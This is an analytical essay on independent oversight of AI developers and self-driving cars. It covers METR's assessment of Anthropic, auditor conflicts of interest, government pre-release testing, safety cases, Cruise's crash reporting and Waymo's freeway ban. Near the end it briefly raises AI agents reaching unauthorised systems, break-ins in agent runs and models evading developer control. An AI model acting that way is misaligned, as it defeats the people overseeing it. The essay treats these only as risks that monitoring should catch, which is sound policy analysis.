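METR published its first large high-access assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models improve one another quickly has less time to notice danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

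They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Readers can't examine most of the reasons for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, especially for a company that has called for slower progress, but the same explanation could apply to almost any useful fact about AI research. By contrast, METR reported no important unexplained redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access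 to their best internal models.

METR could at least compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public sentence gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported, though it was not false.

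In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider could not have responsibly reached that conclusion from the public report alone.

### Bank examiners and company-paid auditors

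Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A bank supervisor works for the state and can demand documents and order changes, and the bank can't remove the supervisor.

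Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors face legal limits on such relationships. This disclosure helps readers judge METR's work, but it doesn't remove the pressure on staff who must criticise a friend's employer.

Even bank supervisors can become too deferential to the banks they oversee. A 2009 report by the finance professor David Beim, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York requested after the 2008 financial crisis, found this problem among the bank's own supervisors, who had been slow to press banks on problems. But reducing supervision can increase risk-taking. In 1983, a regional regulator moved its office from Arkansas to Texas and lost many of its examiners. With less supervision, the savings institutions in its area took more risks than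 similar ones elsewhere (Kandrac and Schlusche 2021, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*). It therefore seems better to rotate evaluators between AI companies than to keep them out.

The evidence on payment is stronger. Between 1971 and mid-1974, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* that Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings on average than Moody's did. When Standard & Poor's began to charge the companies too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

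*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

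METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. They still depend on the companies for access, and an evaluator known for harsh reports might find it harder to get the next invitation. The Gujarat experiment suggests a remedy in which a central body collects fees from developers, chooses the evaluators and checks some of their work, so that developers have no say in who examines them.

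Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules reduce the risk of bias, but each company writes and applies its own.

### Government access before release

A government could require access that a private evaluator can only request. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like licensing, even though the order says it doesn't require a license. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first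 limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The government therefore has some of the power that METR lacks, but uses it much less openly. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the government's tests are good or its decisions consistent. METR's readers at least know that Anthropic redacted evidence, and roughly what kind.

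Thirty days is also enough to test a nearly finished model, but not to follow how a company trains models and uses them internally. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress who want to go further, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, and most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

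If evaluators worked for the government, a company could not end its own inspection. They would still face the problem that Beim found in New York, and a government that presents itself as a champion of its AI industry might not want bad news either. There is a good case for having both government and non-profit evaluators, since non-profits can publish findings that officials can't but have to ask companies for cooperation that officials can compel.

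### Secrets, scarce experts and the power to stop a release

Companies have reason to fear that each additional person with access could leak a model's weights or a training method. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried but failed to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment reduces this risk, because the sensitive material never has to leave. It also means the company controls the tools and could in principle watch what the evaluators look for.

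A shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment of at least three areas, with detailed reports at least every quarter. The areas are the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. If five developers each hosted a separate assessment of each area, evaluators would have to produce 60 reports a year. METR, which also works at OpenAI, needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to produce its single report on Anthropic. At that rate, 60 reports would take about 32 people working all year without a break. This is feasible only if those people have the necessary expertise and the companies don't hire them first.

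AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, but evaluators would need to check its work against a sample that people have read. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has discussed becoming an evaluator at Anthropic.

None of the private evaluators can stop a release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research accepts that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies ignore the findings. Defenders can cite evidence that findings have some influence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then prepared a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version.

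Revising a report costs a company much less than delaying a product, so this is weak evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. The arrangement would be stronger if the developer stated in advance which findings would make it pause, and the evaluators reported publicly whether those conditions were met. In California, a developer that put this promise in its safety framework would break the law by ignoring it. The evaluators would still have no veto, but the Attorney General would have evidence from outside the company.

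## Self-driving cars: reports, tests and monitoring combined

Written reports, tests and in-service monitoring should have a better chance of working well together for self-driving cars than anywhere else in AI. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can halt a product it considers unsafe, which the private evaluators inside AI companies cannot do. It has done so with two leading companies, taking Cruise's cars off the road in 2023 and Waymo's off freeways in November 2026. Car regulators also deal with a harm that police, hospitals and insurers were already counting.

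### Why test drives are not enough

If a company tests its cars on public roads and nobody dies, that may mean very little, because human drivers also go a long way between fatal crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a car's true rate of fatal failures is *p* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). With 95 per cent confidence, a tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate that remains plausible after *n* miles without a failure is about 3/*n*. To get this down to the human rate, the company needs:

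n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover this distance. Testing for less serious outcomes takes far fewer miles because they happen more often. The table applies the same formula to RAND's other figures for human drivers, with the cars averaging 25 miles an hour.

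| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test for deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so the car would cause about 1.5, and its chance of causing none is 22 per cent. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to pass. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes longer than showing that it is as safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the RAND work, puts the driving time needed to show a 20 per cent lower death rate at 225 years.

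The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies often update their software. A strict tester would restart the count after every update.

Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has more or less released its product, and everyone else on those roads is taking part in the test. Regulators therefore have to decide before the best evidence exists, using results from simulators, test tracks and a limited number of road miles.

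### What a safety case adds to a report

A safety case can combine such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed that makers of self-driving vehicles submit one to the regulator, with evidence on the vehicle and its operation, hazard analysis, tests and the company's safety management. The submission would also have to include a "safety argument" explaining why all this evidence together is enough to support the claims.

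A test report can present the same evidence as a safety case but leave out the argument. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to use freeways in dry weather and claims, among other things, that its cars keep out of lanes closed for roadworks. In a test report, it might state that the cars handled 9,990 of 10,000 simulated closures correctly. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why ten failures are tolerable, why the simulated closures resemble real ones, and what the cars do when a road crew moves the cones overnight. If a reviewer discovered that every simulated closure was already marked on the cars' map, the company would have to find a better argument that the simulations resemble real closures or give up the claim.

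Safety cases can still become the kind of ritual that Power described. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and thought that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A company arguing that its own product is safe has a strong incentive to make the same assumption, so its safety case needs a reviewer who is looking for flaws.

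### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, their central principle is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk.

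The maker has to show this in a safety case, and several other duties supply or test the evidence:

- Auditors examine the maker's safety management system, which covers the car's whole life from development to use on the road.
- The maker tests the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that its simulator is realistic enough to trust.
- After release, the maker monitors the cars and reports safety-related incidents and failures to the authorities.
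- Each car carries a device that records safety data for investigators.

The audit covers the maker's process, the tests cover the car's properties, and monitoring covers the car's effects. Most instruments in earlier sections covered only one or two of these. An authority that sees all three is more likely to notice when their results conflict.

The January draft of the rules sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It contains general statements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026)).

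This is a sensible choice for a technology that differs so much between companies, and it is close to what Coglianese and Crum mean by a leash. Authorities must still decide how well a competent driver drives. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one method, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Until authorities share such a reference, two of them could disagree about the same safety case. The forum's experts have been drafting guidance to make authorities' interpretations more consistent.

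The rules are also less settled than much of the news coverage in June suggested, because the forum adopted two texts under different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is already established under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, but each country decides how much of it to put into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that a country that can't adopt the text only has to tell the forum why. China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the draft.

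The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news story, had put the rules' entry into force about a month away. Because the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026, no car had an approval under it, and nobody could yet say whether reports, tests and monitoring work better together than separately.

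### Self-certification in the United States

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes or lights, because federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and the regulator can buy a car and repeat the test. But no federal standard covers how an automated system drives, so manufacturers have nothing to certify about its driving.

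Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. But NHTSA is moving in a similar direction, more slowly. In July 2026 it invited comments on future non-binding guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management and roadworks (GlobalAutoRegs). The comment period runs until July 2027.

The main federal instrument is a requirement, in force since 2021, that companies report crashes involving their automated systems to NHTSA. The agency has asked to renew the requirement for three years, in a version it describes as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information. States can add their own controls. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

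### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

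Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The day after the crash, Cruise showed DMV officials a video that, the officials said, ended when the car first stopped. They learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

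Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the company had meant to play all of it but that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing the end. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. By then more than 100 employees knew. The law firm found bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof of a plan to deceive them. But Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

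Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total: $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine, and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines alone could hardly have changed its plans. Losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business a year later.

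Cruise left out part of what happened when it reported the crash in the first few days, even though it had a duty to report and the crash had happened on a city street, with police and an ambulance at the scene. The omission came out because the car had recorded the event and more than one agency was asking about it. Developers of frontier models also write their own incident reports, usually about events no outsider saw.

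### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now runs the largest American robotaxi service. Three comparisons of its crash record with human driving use different kinds of data. Waymo published the newest in September 2026. The most thorough independent one is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the third, in which Di Lillo and colleagues compared insurance claims.

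| Analysis | Driverless miles | What it compares | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Crashes in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault | 82% for injury crashes; 95% for serious injury or worse |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes that people would typically report to the police, in four cities | 68% for all such crashes; 81% for injury crashes |
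| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25 million | Liability insurance claims | 88% for property damage; 92% for injury |

Waymo's 82 per cent reduction corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, compared with about 185 for Waymo. The company chose the method and the human benchmark, which is a reason to want an independent check.

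IIHS compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its researchers started with 736 reported crashes and read the descriptions by hand to exclude those too minor for a police report and those in which the car was not driving itself, which left 64 (AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, Waymo's rate could be anywhere between about 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate. Even if the researchers had wrongly excluded another 64 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 37 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

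The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a collision. This benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. The data also end in 2024, and Waymo has changed its software since then.

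The evidence on deaths is still thin. Waymo took years of commercial service to reach 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. If analysts exclude crashes like this one, for which the robotaxi was not to blame, they must do the same for human drivers, which is much harder with ordinary police data. Kalra and Paddock's RAND benchmark also covers all American roads, while most of Waymo's miles come from city streets.

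IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting both the crashes and the mileage of automated vehicles, since reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Mileage is needed to interpret crash counts, because ten crashes would be a terrible record over 100,000 miles but an excellent one over 100 million.

### Taken off the freeway without a crash

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless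 freeway rides in its other markets.

The ban is compatible with the good crash figures. IIHS's data include no driverless freeway miles, because Waymo only began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The crash figures cover only the conditions in which the cars drove, which is why the UN rules require manufacturers to define an operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system).

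The incidents also call into question the 3/*n* formula's assumption that each mile is an independent trial. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a fault can appear in many cars at once, whereas a drunk driver impairs the driving of only one car. Three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same closure. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the UN rules (GlobalAutoRegs).

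The DMV had good reason to keep Waymo off the freeways before the failures produced a measurable crash rate. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July, but its cars still entered closures, where road crews have little protection from a car at freeway speed. Waymo might reasonably object that the DMV is demanding perfection from cars that are safer than people, and keeping passengers in human-driven cars does put them at greater risk if those cars crash more. The DMV left the service on city streets alone, and Waymo can return to the freeways once it shows that its cars respond safely to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

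### From cars to general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model has thousands of tasks, unlike a self-driving car, which has one. The model's developer could still write a safety case for a particular use, claiming, for example, that the supermarket's recipe chatbot does not suggest dangerous food to customers who mention an allergy. A safety case for everything the model might do would be far harder to write, and a reviewer would struggle to tell whether it was complete.

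Running enough trials is less of an obstacle for software than for cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one agent run in a million ends in a break-in, a developer would need about 3 million runs without a break-in. That is feasible, since OpenAI searched billions of runs in the review that uncovered the Medicare breach.

Failures are harder to count for AI systems than for cars, and representative test runs are harder to choose. A crash leaves physical damage and usually a witness, but a computer break-in may leave only a few lines in a log that nobody has read. Past driving in Phoenix is a fair guide to next month's driving there, but someone who wants help with a weapon does not pick questions at random and will keep rephrasing until one works. A developer can't use the formula to estimate the risk from that person, however many ordinary conversations it has tested.

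Human baselines exist for some uses of AI. A company could compare a CV-screening tool with its recruiters, as Amsterdam compared Smart Check with its caseworkers. For help with biological weapons, the relevant baseline is what the same person could do without the model. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left this uncertain for beginners. No useful human rate exists for a model that evades its developer's control.

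AI governance could more easily copy the link between claims made before release and monitoring afterwards. TRL, a British transport research company, proposed that manufacturers specify in the safety case what they must monitor to check that its arguments still hold. The developer of an AI agent could state which outside systems the agent may reach, and then record every attempt to reach others, even if harmless. The DMV acted when cars entered closures they should have stayed out of, without waiting for an injury. California's law on frontier models, by contrast, treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.
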